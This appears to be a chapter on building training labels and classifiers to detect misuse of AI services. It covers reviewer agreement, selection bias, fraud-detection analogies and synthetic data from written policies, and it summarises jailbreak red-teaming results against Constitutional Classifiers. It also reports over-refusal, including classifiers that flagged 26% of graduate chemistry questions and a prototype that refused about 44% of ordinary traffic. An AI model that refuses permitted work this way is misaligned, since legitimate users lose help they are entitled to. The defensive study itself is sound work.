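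Experts agree better with each other, though far from perfectly. In *FUSE* (2026), three specialists in chemical and biological safety reached a kappa of 0.68 on whether responses were harmful. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports 0.55 for human annotators of user prompts, and their labels contradicted the dataset's original ones for 27.5% of the prompts. These were deliberately difficult prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong, but a company's reviewers also spend much of their time on borderline cases. Automatic judges do no better. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between pairs of safety models ranged from 0.47 to 0.66.

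Much of the disagreement comes from vague policies. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote long policies with rulings on borderline cases, including over 300 lines for harassment alone. Three people and three models from different companies applied them to 392 test conversations. On non-violent crime, the people failed to agree unanimously on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. The gap was small for harassment, at 4.3% against 3.8%. When the human and model majorities differed, they found that people had often reacted to alarming words without applying the rules, or had labelled a conversation only under a neighbouring category.

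On real ChatGPT conversations, the long policies cut disagreement between the stronger models to under 3 per 1,000. That rate is impressive for harassment but too high for the rarest harms, because at a base rate of 0.01%, 3 disagreements per 1,000 would mean 30 disputed conversations for each harmful one. Models can also agree and still be wrong. In *FUSE*, the model judge ranked responses in roughly the same order as the experts but scored their harmfulness about 18 points higher. A company that applied the experts' cut-off to the model's scores would label too much as harmful.

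Berlin and Swanda also give each conversation two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If an attacker asks for help and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. A single label can't distinguish this case from one where a curious student receives a dangerous answer. A company may want to ban the attacker but, in the student's case, only correct the model's answer.

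Appeals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals from January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with 4% in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025). The success rate doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because some innocent users will open another account instead of appealing, and some guilty ones will appeal anyway. The 2026 bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, so a reversal may not involve a misuse classifier.

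Investigators can read an account's whole history and connect it with other accounts, so their labels are probably the most reliable. But they rarely look at accounts that haven't drawn attention. A company can widen the search by running a newer classifier over stored conversations, much as Joyce and colleagues rescanned old files. Any misuse found this way is especially useful for training, because the earlier classifier missed it.

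Outside tips can reveal misuse that every internal check has missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside automated detection. For serious misuse, useful tips are more likely to come from someone other than the user, such as the police or the target of a phishing email. A few tips may be deliberately false. Child-abuse images are a rare case where a company can get a near-certain label at once, by comparing an upload with a database of known images. Such matches produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US clearing house for these cases in the first half of 2026. A list of known requests would work much less well for weapons, because users can word the same question in countless ways.

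### When nobody complains

A bank's waiting period works because most victims eventually complain. Let *b* be the base rate and *q* the share of harmful cases that someone reports. Once the reports are in, the share of unreported cases that are harmful is

*b* × (1 − *q*) / (1 − *b* × *q*)

Suppose 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and cardholders report 90% of the fraud within a month. Among payments still undisputed after that month, only 0.01% are fraudulent, a tenth of the original rate. Now suppose 0.01% of exchanges with an AI system are harmful and people report 1% of those. Among unreported exchanges, 0.0099% are still harmful. Waiting longer would hardly help, because victims seldom learn that an AI system was involved. Someone who collects instructions for a weapon may also wait years to act, or never act, and until they do there is no victim.

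Labeling every unreported exchange harmless is correct for nearly all of them, but it can mislabel most of the harmful ones. Suppose that a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones and the company finds five. The other 95 will be labeled harmless in its training data. If they resemble the five, the classifier learns that such requests are usually harmless. If they are better disguised, it learns to let disguised requests through. The company won't see the problem in its own tests, because they use the same labels. A classifier that catches only the five known cases will appear to have a recall of 100%, when its true recall is 5%.

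Security researchers also have difficulty confirming that a computer is clean. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines copies of computer memory that are labeled virus-free because of the folder they came from. Confirming that label would take an independent check, such as rebuilding the machine from trusted software, and none of the paper's datasets records one.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled cases

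A team can instead treat unreported exchanges as unlabelled. *Positive and unlabelled learning* uses a set of known harmful cases and a large mixture in which most cases are harmless and some are not. For an exchange *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that it is harmful and *g*(*x*) the probability that it carries a "harmful" label. Let *c* be the chance that a harmful exchange gets labelled. If harmless exchanges never receive the label, and *c* is the same for every harmful exchange, then

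*g*(*x*) = *c* × *p*(*x*)

The team trains an ordinary classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled exchanges, which gives an estimate of *g*, and divides by *c*. If the company finds 20% of harmful exchanges, a score of 0.1 means a 50% probability of harm. The team can rank exchanges correctly without knowing *c*, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. A ranking is enough to choose the 300 most suspicious cases for review.

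Estimating *c* is harder. Five labels per million exchanges could mean that five are harmful and the company found them all, or that 100 are harmful and it found 5%. One common method sets aside some known harmful cases and takes their average score as *c*. This works if no harmless exchange looks like those cases. When students and attackers ask the same questions, the method underestimates *c* and makes every exchange look more dangerous than it is.

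For AI misuse, the weakest assumption is that *c* is constant. Suppose half of all harmful requests are openly worded and the company finds 50% of them, but it finds only 1% of the disguised half. The average *c* is 25.5%. A disguised request that is 80% likely to be harmful gets a score of 0.008, which the correction turns into a probability of 3%. An open request that is 10% likely to be harmful gets a corrected probability of 20%. Both the probabilities and the ranking are wrong, so the most dangerous requests may never reach a reviewer.

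Card fraud fits the assumption better, because cardholders read their statements whether or not the classifier raised an alarm, though they presumably overlook small payments more often. With AI misuse, many cases are labelled only because an existing classifier flagged them. Adding red-team records doesn't solve this, because if the positives come from testers and the unlabelled cases from customers, the classifier may learn to recognise testers rather than misuse.

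If the team knew *c* for each kind of request, it could divide by 50% for open requests and 1% for disguised ones. To estimate those rates, it would have to check some exchanges that the classifier had not flagged. For a kind of misuse that the company has never found, *c* is zero, so the team cannot make this correction.

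## Choosing which cases human reviewers should label

Reviewers who can read 300 exchanges a day will see only a tiny part of an AI service's traffic, so the service needs a way to choose which exchanges they read. In card fraud detection, investigators usually check the payments that the classifier scores highest. Their verdicts become training data for the next version of the classifier, which is then used to select the next day's cases.

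### How the loop creates blind spots

Labels from this loop have *selection bias* because they cover cases that the classifier scored as suspicious, which differ from traffic as a whole. The loop also corrects only false positives. If a misuse classifier gives high scores to chemistry homework, reviewers will mark the homework harmless, and the next version will learn from their labels. But if it gives low scores to a new kind of request for malware, no reviewer sees those requests, and nobody outside the company is likely to report them. If the company then labels them harmless in the training data, the next version may score such requests even lower.

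Insurers have the same difficulty, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) modelled an insurer that estimates how strongly each feature of a claim points to fraud, investigates the claim with the highest estimated probability of fraud, updates its estimates and repeats. Their simulations suggest that this insurer can fail to learn the right weights for those features however many claims it investigates. The insurer fails because it lacks evidence about the claims it never investigates, not because it updates its estimates incorrectly. Revelas and colleagues prove that it can update as though it had picked claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on what it has already observed.

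Revelas and colleagues' remedy is to select claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. The insurer is then 100 times as likely to investigate a claim with a 10% probability of fraud as one with a 0.1% probability, but every claim has some chance of being investigated. In simulations, this rule appeared to produce the right weights, though they only conjecture about the conditions that would guarantee this.

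### Separate classifiers for fresh and old labels

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied the loop on more than 75 million online card payments by Europeans, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. The payments come from two datasets, one covering September 2013 to January 2014 and the other August 2014 to May 2015. In most experiments they assumed that investigators check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrive after a week. They hid the card number from the classifiers, which could otherwise have scored well by recognising cards with an earlier fraud. A real bank would already have blocked those cards.

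Their main measure is *alert precision at k*, where *k* is the number of alerts that investigators can check in a day:

alert precision at *k* = frauds among the *k* highest-scoring payments / *k*

This measure ignores how the classifier ranks payments that nobody will check. A second version counts cards instead of payments, since one call to a cardholder settles all the recent payments on a card. Even a perfect ranking scores low on a day with little fraud, so a third version divides card precision by the highest value achievable that day. If investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the day's 50 fraudulent ones, card precision is 40% and the adjusted figure is 80%. An AI company could calculate the equivalent of card precision as soon as its reviewers finish, but the adjusted figure also requires the total number of harmful cases, which the company may never know.

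The investigators' labels, or feedback, are recent and rich in fraud, but the classifier chose the cases. The delayed labels cover all payments, but they are at least a week old and nearly all genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that the two sets pose different learning problems. Pooling them also drowns the feedback, because each day brings feedback on 100 cards and, in the later dataset, delayed labels for about 185,000 payments. Their system therefore keeps the two apart:

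1. Score each new payment with a *feedback classifier* and a *delayed classifier*, and average the two probabilities.
2. Rank the payments and send the 100 most suspicious cards to investigators.
3. Retrain the feedback classifier on the last 15 days of investigators' labels.
4. Retrain the delayed classifier on the eight most recent days for which all labels have arrived.
5. Start again the next day.

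The score that decides the ranking is

*P*(fraud) = 0.5 × *P*(feedback classifier) + 0.5 × *P*(delayed classifier)

The researchers also checked which weight would have worked best each day. The best weight averaged 0.52 and hardly improved the results, so they kept 0.5.

The table compares this system with four others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment, so it reflects the whole ranking.

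| Labels used for training | Alert precision, 2013–14 | Alert precision, 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and delayed, trained separately and averaged | 75% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Every payment of the past week, correctly labelled | 58% | 63% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and delayed, pooled | 54% | 61% | 0.91 |
| Delayed only | 50% | 57% | 0.94 |

Averaging beat pooling by 21 percentage points on the earlier data and 16 on the later data. In 2014–15, 37 of every 100 cards checked were fraudulent with averaging, compared with 25 with the pooled classifier.

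The third row is an ideal that no bank could achieve, yet the feedback classifier had higher alert precision with only a small fraction of the labels. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to rank the riskiest payments best when it trains on equally risky examples. Over the whole ranking, however, the feedback classifier was the worst of the five. A misuse team that tracks only alert precision could miss how badly its classifier ranks cases below the top of the list.

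To simulate an abrupt change, the researchers joined non-consecutive months into ten short streams. After the join, card precision fell by 7.7% for the combined system and 12.5% for the delayed classifier. This doesn't show that keeping the labels apart helped, because the delayed classifier had no fresh labels at all. In an earlier paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues built three such streams and included a pooled classifier, which allows that comparison. In one stream, alert precision fell from 79% to 59% for the combined system and from 76% to 39% for the pooled one. In another, precision fell by about nine points for both, and in the third, it rose for both. The combined system was more precise before and after the change in all three streams, but it clearly reduced the drop in only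 one.

In the larger study, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues write that a static classifier, trained once and never updated, "outperforms" the regularly updated delayed classifier, and they take this as evidence of concept drift. This is evidently a slip, because drift would make the static classifier do worse, and their own figures show that it did. With a label delay of 15 days, its card precision was 20% against the delayed classifier's 24% on the earlier data, and 23% against 24% on the later data. Still, the one-point gap on the later data is weak support for the claim that drift was serious. The ideal classifier is better evidence, because it used data from about as many days as the delayed classifier, but more recent ones, and reached 63% alert precision against 57%.

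### Why the standard correction failed

Statisticians often correct selection bias with *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to the kinds of case that the selection process tends to leave out:

weight = overall chance of selection / chance of selection for a case like this one

Importance weighting lowered the feedback classifier's alert precision from 73% to 59% on the earlier data and from 73% to 68% on the later data. Investigators are sent payments that look fraudulent, so the payments most likely to be fraud have the highest chance of selection and get the lowest weights. The weighting therefore reduced the influence of the examples that mattered most for finding fraud. When the researchers drew labelled payments at random from those above €500, importance weighting worked as intended.

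Weighting faces a further obstacle when investigators check only the top of the list, because payments with no chance of selection never appear among the labelled cases and so can't be given extra weight. Random checks remove this obstacle by giving every case a known chance of selection. Revelas and colleagues mention an earlier study of insurance fraud that could correct the bias because the insurer had investigated some claims at random.

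### Highest scores, borderline scores or random cases

*Active learning* means letting a learning method choose which cases people label. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) compared several ways of choosing on 12 million card payments over 60 days, again with 100 checks a day. The baseline used every check on the payments with the highest scores. The alternatives used five of the 100 checks on random payments, on payments the classifier was least certain about, or on a mixture of the two. None of these beat the baseline on precision among the top 100, and random checks did significantly worse.

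Cards with borderline scores may be less likely to be fraudulent than their scores suggest. The classifier was trained on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, so a score of 0.5 did not mean a 50% chance of fraud. Only 0.35% of cards scoring between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent, compared with 0.13% of all cards, 23% of those scoring above 0.95 and 62% of those scoring above 0.99.

The method that did help was adding 1,000 random unchecked payments to the training data each day and labelling them all genuine. This raised precision by 5.84% and required no extra reviews. Nearly all of those labels are correct because fraud is rare, and the added data includes the ordinary payments that are missing from the investigators' cases. Precision peaked at about 4,000 added payments, or 2% of the day's total, and declined beyond that, probably because the training data then had too many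 genuine cases relative to frauds.

Labelling a small random sample of unreviewed traffic as harmless should also work well for AI misuse. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a daily sample of 1,000 will contain a mislabelled harmful exchange about once in 100 days. Labelling all unreviewed traffic as harmless would mislabel every harmful exchange in it.

Malware researchers have also sent reviewers the highest-scoring cases. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) used 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years and retrained their detector every week. They labelled a program malicious if antivirus engines already detected it or their current detector gave it a very high score. Reviewers received the highest-scoring programs among the rest, and the researchers labelled those left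 unreviewed as benign. Under this rule a review changes a label only when the reviewer finds malware, so the best programs to review are those most likely to be malicious. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that treat unreviewed exchanges as harmless.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware with no reviews, 77% with ten a day and 89% with 80 a day. The first ten daily reviews therefore added an average of half a percentage point each, and the next 70 about a sixth of a point each. Going beyond about 80 a day added little. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, choosing the most uncertain programs for review gave a detection rate 17 points lower than the full method's. Part of this gap presumably comes from the method's other features, such as automatically relabelling programs with very high scores. The method also gave ten times the normal weight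 to programs that a reviewer had cleared, because these look malicious and it takes a strong correction to stop a detector from flagging them.

Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers in this study. As each reviewer's label, they used the verdict of a scan made at least eight months after the program first appeared, which is better than most analysts could give on the day. When the simulated reviewers instead recognised 90% of malware and mislabelled 5% of benign programs as malware, detection at 80 reviews a day fell from 89% to 82%.

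Neither study shows that random checks are useless. Carcillo and colleagues made 300 of them, five a day for 60 days. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, those would be expected to find less than one fraud, so the experiment could measure the drawbacks of random checks but had almost no chance of showing a benefit. The malware study had about 1,200 programs a day, and its reviewers saw roughly one in 15, whereas the AI service's reviewers would read three exchanges in every 100,000. Carcillo and colleagues also describe research on changing data in which uncertain cases helped a classifier follow changes near its decision boundary, while random cases were better at revealing changes far from it. A new kind of misuse that the classifier scores as clearly safe would be far from the boundary.

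A team can adjust its mixture of strategies as it labels cases. *Computer-Assisted Fraud Detection, From Active Learning to Reward Maximization* (2018) presents an algorithm that chooses among several strategies, each with its own probability of being used. When a strategy finds fraud, the algorithm raises that strategy's probability, within upper and lower limits that make it easier to switch later. The lower limit would matter a great deal for AI misuse, because random checks would almost never find any, and the algorithm would cut them to the minimum even if they were valuable for other reasons.

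### Whether investigators will check harmless cases

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues reject active learning for card fraud. They expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and each such check would leave a riskier payment unexamined. They did not test this expectation, and it may be too pessimistic. Carcillo and colleagues used data from Worldline, the payments company that employed one of Dal Pozzolo's co-authors, and thought the company could ask its investigators to make five exploratory checks in every 100.

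An AI company has more freedom to check random cases than a fraud team does. A fraud investigator has to phone a cardholder about a payment that was probably fine, while a reviewer of AI conversations only has to read. The company can mix random exchanges into the queue without marking them, so reviewers can't skip them and don't know what verdict to expect. But each random check still takes the place of a riskier case, and how much that matters depends on the numbers.

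### Dividing 300 reviews

At the service with 10 million exchanges and 100 harmful ones a day, the strict threshold flags 270 exchanges, 70 of them harmful. Another 4,825 exchanges, 25 of them harmful, lie between the strict and lenient thresholds. The remaining five harmful exchanges are among the almost 10 million below the lenient threshold. If the team follows the rule of Revelas and colleagues and its probabilities are right, it should divide 300 reviews among the three groups in the ratio 70 to 25 to 5, giving them 210, 75 and 15. In the table, the last 15 are instead a random sample of all traffic.

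| Slice | Reviews a day | Harmful exchanges found | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 210 | About 54 a day | Users to act against, and common false alarms |
| Borderline scores | 75 | About three a week | Misuse that the classifier half misses, and unclear rules |
| Random | 15 | One in 18 years | Changes in ordinary traffic, and reviewers' false alarms |

If the team instead read the 270 highest-scoring exchanges and 30 borderline ones, it would find about 70 harmful exchanges a day, around 15 more than with the split. Under the split, the system can still refuse those extra exchanges automatically, but the team loses scarce positive examples and the chance to investigate the users.

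The borderline cases are worth labeling mainly because many will be *hard negatives*, harmless exchanges that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a security student's question about an old piece of malware. Training on these helps the classifier learn to distinguish the two. Disagreements among reviewers also show where the written policy is vague.

At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 15 random checks a day would find a fraud about once a month, but serious AI misuse is too rare for random reviews to find the cases a classifier misses. Random reviews still show what ordinary users do and provide reliable examples of harmless use. They also help catch reviewers' errors, since a "harmful" verdict on a random exchange is probably a mistake.

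OpenAI used a similar three-way split for a content filter. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scored a large random sample of user traffic with the latest version of the filter. They sent annotators some samples at random, some with scores above a threshold for each category, and some with scores near 0.5. They adjusted the mixture over time to favor the categories that most needed improvement. Active learning captured up to 22 times as many undesired examples for rare categories, and the filter's performance on them improved up to tenfold. These categories were still much more common than misuse in the running example. Self-harm made up 0.04% of prompts and hateful threats 0.017%, which is 17 times the rate of misuse in the running example.

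They also had to change how they audited annotators, because overall agreement is not very informative when nearly everything is harmless. For each category, they drew ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired, to find false alarms, and ten that the model scored above 50%, to get some idea of what annotators had missed.

### Letting a model read first

A language model can search far more traffic than people can. Suppose that 100,000 unflagged exchanges a day concern biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and that all five missed cases are among them. If the team spent its 15 random reviews there, it would find a harmful exchange about once every four years. If a stronger model first read all 100,000, recognised three of the five harmful ones and wrongly flagged 0.02% of the rest, it would pass on 23 exchanges. Reviewing 15 of those would uncover about two harmful ones a day. These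 rates are invented, and the example assumes that the model's mistakes differ from the classifier's. If both learned from the same labels, the model may overlook the same cases, so a few reviews should still go to exchanges that neither flagged.

Google has used models this way to choose which cases experts label. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds where its positive and negative labels overlap, and experts label only those confusing cases. The team retrains the model on the experts' labels and repeats the process, using Cohen's kappa to track the model's agreement with the experts. This reportedly reduced the training data by a factor of up to 10,000. Like other methods that select cases near the decision boundary, this one is suited to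 refining a distinction the model has already partly learned, but it may never select cases from regions where the model is confidently wrong.

In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) filtered out duplicate ads, grouped similar ones, had a language model review one ad from each group and applied its verdict to the others. This cut the number of reviews more than a thousandfold and achieved twice the recall of a baseline without a language model. Grouping would help an AI company with copied attack prompts, which may appear thousands of times in almost the same words. It is riskier for ordinary questions, because one verdict could cover both a student and an attacker.

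Privacy limits which conversations reviewers can label. Reviewers have a reason to read flagged exchanges, but a random sample consists almost entirely of innocent people's conversations. Markov and colleagues masked personal information before anyone labelled the samples. Masking protects users, but it can also hide evidence, such as the name of the person a phishing message targets. A company could sample only from users who agree to have their conversations read, though attackers are unlikely to agree. Or it could have a model read the random sample and show reviewers only the exchanges it finds suspicious. Reviewers would then not read most users' conversations, but the labels for those conversations would be the model's own and would miss any misuse it fails to recognize. If a company forbids people to read any unflagged conversation, its reviewers can correct false alarms but will never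 see the misuse that the classifier missed.

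## Writing synthetic examples when real harmful ones are missing

Reviewers can only label misuse that someone has already attempted, and a company may have no confirmed examples of the most serious kinds. Fraud and spam teams seldom had this problem for long, because people soon complained about new scams. Unlike those teams, an AI company can use a language model to write the missing examples. The company describes what it wants to block, has the model write requests and replies that fit the description, and trains a classifier on them.

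### Interpolating between known cases

The older fields did make artificial positives, but they made them out of real ones. The best-known method is SMOTE, the "synthetic minority over-sampling technique" that Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) introduced in *SMOTE*. More than 34,000 works now cite it, according to Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. The method takes a known positive *a*, picks at random one of its five nearest neighbours among the other positives, *b*, and draws a random number *λ* between 0 and 1. Then

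new example = *a* + *λ* × (*b* − *a*)

Suppose one known fraud is a payment of €100 at 1:00 a.m. and another is a payment of €300 at 3:00 a.m. With *λ* = 0.25, SMOTE produces a synthetic fraud of €150 at 1:30 a.m.

SMOTE places every new example on the line between two old ones. If all the known frauds are small payments at night, it will never produce a large one at noon. A hundred requests for phishing emails can't yield a request about a pathogen, and a team with no positives has nothing to interpolate between. SMOTE also works on numbers, while a conversation is text. A team could average the numerical representations of two requests, but the result might not match any sentence a person would write. Even for payments SMOTE has drawbacks, since resampling damages a classifier's probability estimates, as Intharah and colleagues note.

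A written policy can cover misuse that nobody has tried yet. Synthetic examples based on the policy are limited by what its writers thought of and what the model can write.

### From a policy to a training set

Anthropic's researchers published a detailed account of this approach in January 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the policy a constitution, and their worked example concerns chemical weapons. The process has six steps:

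1. Write two lists of rules. One covers restricted content, such as the production of the most tightly controlled chemical agents. The other covers permitted content, such as school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking.
2. Have a model that was never trained to refuse write requests across all these categories, then harmful and harmless replies to each request.
3. Remove accidental refusals. Even this model sometimes refuses or wanders off the subject, and a refusal filed under "harmful" would teach the classifier the wrong thing. A second model finds and discards such cases.
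4. Vary the wording by translating and paraphrasing the examples, changing the instructions around them and adding known styles of attack.
5. Run automated red teaming, in which a model reads descriptions of known attack techniques and writes new attacks. The successful ones can join the training set.
6. Add a pool of ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors and not from customers.

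The team then trained two language models on the data, one to check the user's input and one to check the reply as the main model writes it. When the company changes a rule, it can generate new data without waiting for anyone to try to break the new rule.

### Why harmless examples help catch harmful ones

The list of permitted content raises recall and also helps avoid flagging innocent users. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic harmless examples but kept the contractors' pool. Adding the synthetic examples back improved robustness against attacks by over 40%.

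Training on more harmless chemistry helps a classifier catch more attacks because it lets the team lower the threshold for flagging. Suppose a team tests its classifier on 10,000 harmless chemistry questions and allows at most 50 false positives. If 400 of the questions score above 0.6, the team has to raise the threshold, perhaps to 0.9, and the classifier then misses every attack that scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Training on more harmless chemistry pushes those 400 scores down, so the team can lower the threshold and catch the attacks in between.

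Sharma and colleagues' permitted list had three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless talk about everything else, and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. Removing any of the three made the classifiers worse. Phishing belongs on the list because the classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content. If every crime in the training data involved chemicals, the classifier could learn to recognise criminal intent in general and would then flag harmful requests that had nothing to do with chemistry.

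The most instructive harmless examples are hard negatives, which differ from a harmful case in one respect that matters. *AdaGuard: An Adaptive Guard Model with User-defined Policies* (2026) builds these for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It changes one recorded fact, such as whether the user had authorisation, while keeping the policy fixed, and it also changes a condition in the policy while keeping the interaction fixed. A misuse team could write similar pairs, such as a student's question about an old piece of malware and a request for a working copy.

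Hard negatives can resemble harmful examples too closely, however. To balance the attacks from red teaming, Sharma and colleagues generated about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. In preliminary experiments, some of these "benign" examples were so similar to the restricted categories that they made the labels noisy. The team therefore excluded all red-teaming data from the system used for its main automated results, so those results do not depend on step 5.

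The generated attacks also caused problems. Many no longer expressed the original question, and training on this mislabelled noise made the classifiers worse. Training on every attack that got a harmful reply made the classifiers refuse too often. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each reply with an unrestricted model's answer to the original question and kept the attack only if the two overlapped enough. They offer this as practical advice and say they did not test all of it in controlled experiments. The advice is still plausible, because bad synthetic positives can easily outnumber a handful of real ones.

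### The results in 2025

For the automated test, the team trained classifiers from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks included techniques absent from the training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of these held-out attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, its refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference of about 19 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

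On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, an extra 0.38% would mean 38,000 more refusals a day, compared with about 5,000 for the 2026 successor. These refusals would also affect some users much more than others. The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem was that a small model could not handle advanced chemistry.

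The 95% figure covers a narrow range of subjects, because all the attacks tried to get answers to the same ten questions. It shows that the classifiers handled unfamiliar wording, but it is much weaker evidence that they would handle unfamiliar kinds of harm.

The paper's other well-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which an estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking. None found a single approach that got it to answer all ten test questions, even with half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

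### Labelling real traffic instead

OpenAI trained its 2022 content filter on both labelled traffic and synthetic text. At the start, when they had almost no training data, Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write examples about self-harm from templates that varied the narrator, the setting and the quality of the spelling. Later they compared three training sets, each containing the one before. The scores in the table summarise precision and recall on real traffic, where 1 is perfect.

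| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 labelled from real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Graphic violence | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Real traffic helped far more than synthetic text in all three categories. For self-harm and violence, the comparison isn't a fair test of synthetic data, because the 69,000 synthetic examples were apparently templates designed to correct mistakes about hateful content. They clearly improved results on hateful content, though real examples still helped more.

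Markov and colleagues also tried generating twice as many examples as they already had and trusting the prompt for the labels, so if it asked for harmful text, they labelled the result harmful. This made the filter worse. They suspected that the noise confused a model that already had plenty of good data. Anthropic's method also takes its labels from the prompt, but it uses better models to write the text and a filter to remove failures.

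For the rarest harms, most positives will have to be synthetic because real traffic contains too few. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, each round of active learning scored 500,000 samples of traffic and sent about 2,000 to annotators. If one exchange in 100,000 were harmful, those 500,000 samples would contain five positives, and even a perfect search would need 200 rounds to find 1,000. Real traffic is still an excellent source of hard negatives, and of positives for common harms such as harassment.

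### Giving the policy to a general model

A company can also skip training a classifier and show a general model the policy with each exchange, so that rule changes take effect at once. In early 2025 the AI safety organisation CeSIA tested a simpler version, asking general models whether a prompt was harmful or benign without giving them a policy. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that these models beat every specialised filter in the comparison, on a score that gave half its weight to avoiding false alarms. The test used 990 plainly worded prompts and over 5,000 disguised variants. Two of the filters caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in some of the most dangerous categories. Their makers had designed them to spot attack techniques rather than harmful subjects, which partly excuses the failure, but a customer relying on one would still have been unprotected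 against those questions.

Training can still help despite this result. CeSIA could not include Anthropic's classifiers, which are not public, but Sharma and colleagues compared them with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from instructions. The small trained classifiers resisted attacks better, even when the instructions included 32 worked examples, and they cost less to run. The two findings are compatible because the classifiers were general language models before this training. A filter needs a capable underlying model, and training on good examples improves it further.

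Developers have since trained models specifically to read policies. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to give the right verdict under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the safeguard models are too slow and expensive to read everything on a large platform. It recommends them where harms are changing quickly or developers have too few examples to train on.

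*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. A model reads a conversation and a policy and must identify every rule the conversation breaks and no others. The rules are independent at the first level and linked by exceptions and conditions at the second. At the third, the whole policy uses invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety.

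| Conversations with every violated rule correctly named | Independent rules | Linked rules | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures understate how well the models judge individual rules, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The first level has about 16 rules per policy. If errors were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time would get all 16 right in about 52% of conversations, which is close to GPT-5.5's result. At the third level, with 33 rules, GPT-5.5's 12.9% corresponds to about 94% per rule, so much of the decline comes from longer policies. The safeguard model's accuracy does fall sharply on linked rules, but most of that drop disappears when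 the model judges one rule at a time with the relevant exceptions beside it. A company could do the same, but it would need many more calls to the model.

Judging a whole exchange is easier than listing every rule it breaks, and small models may be good enough at it. *AdaGuard: Enhancing Safety and Policy Compliance* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on policies kept out of training, against 88.8 for a general model several times larger. That is still far from the error rates needed for rare harms. A model that applies a written policy may be more useful for checking synthetic examples before training, where it processes thousands of texts rather than millions and its mistakes don't directly affect users.

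### When the classifier learns the writer and not the harm

A classifier trained on synthetic data can learn to detect writing style instead of harm, and this failure is especially hard to notice. Suppose a language model writes all the harmful requests and people write all the harmless ones. The model's prose is tidy and correctly spelled, while people's messages are short and full of typing errors. The classifier can then separate the two classes almost perfectly by style, and it will also get an excellent score on a test set made the same way. On live traffic, it will miss attackers who type carelessly and flag harmless users who paste in AI-written text. If 2% of 10 million daily messages were harmless but contained such text, the classifier could raise 200,000 false alarms a day.

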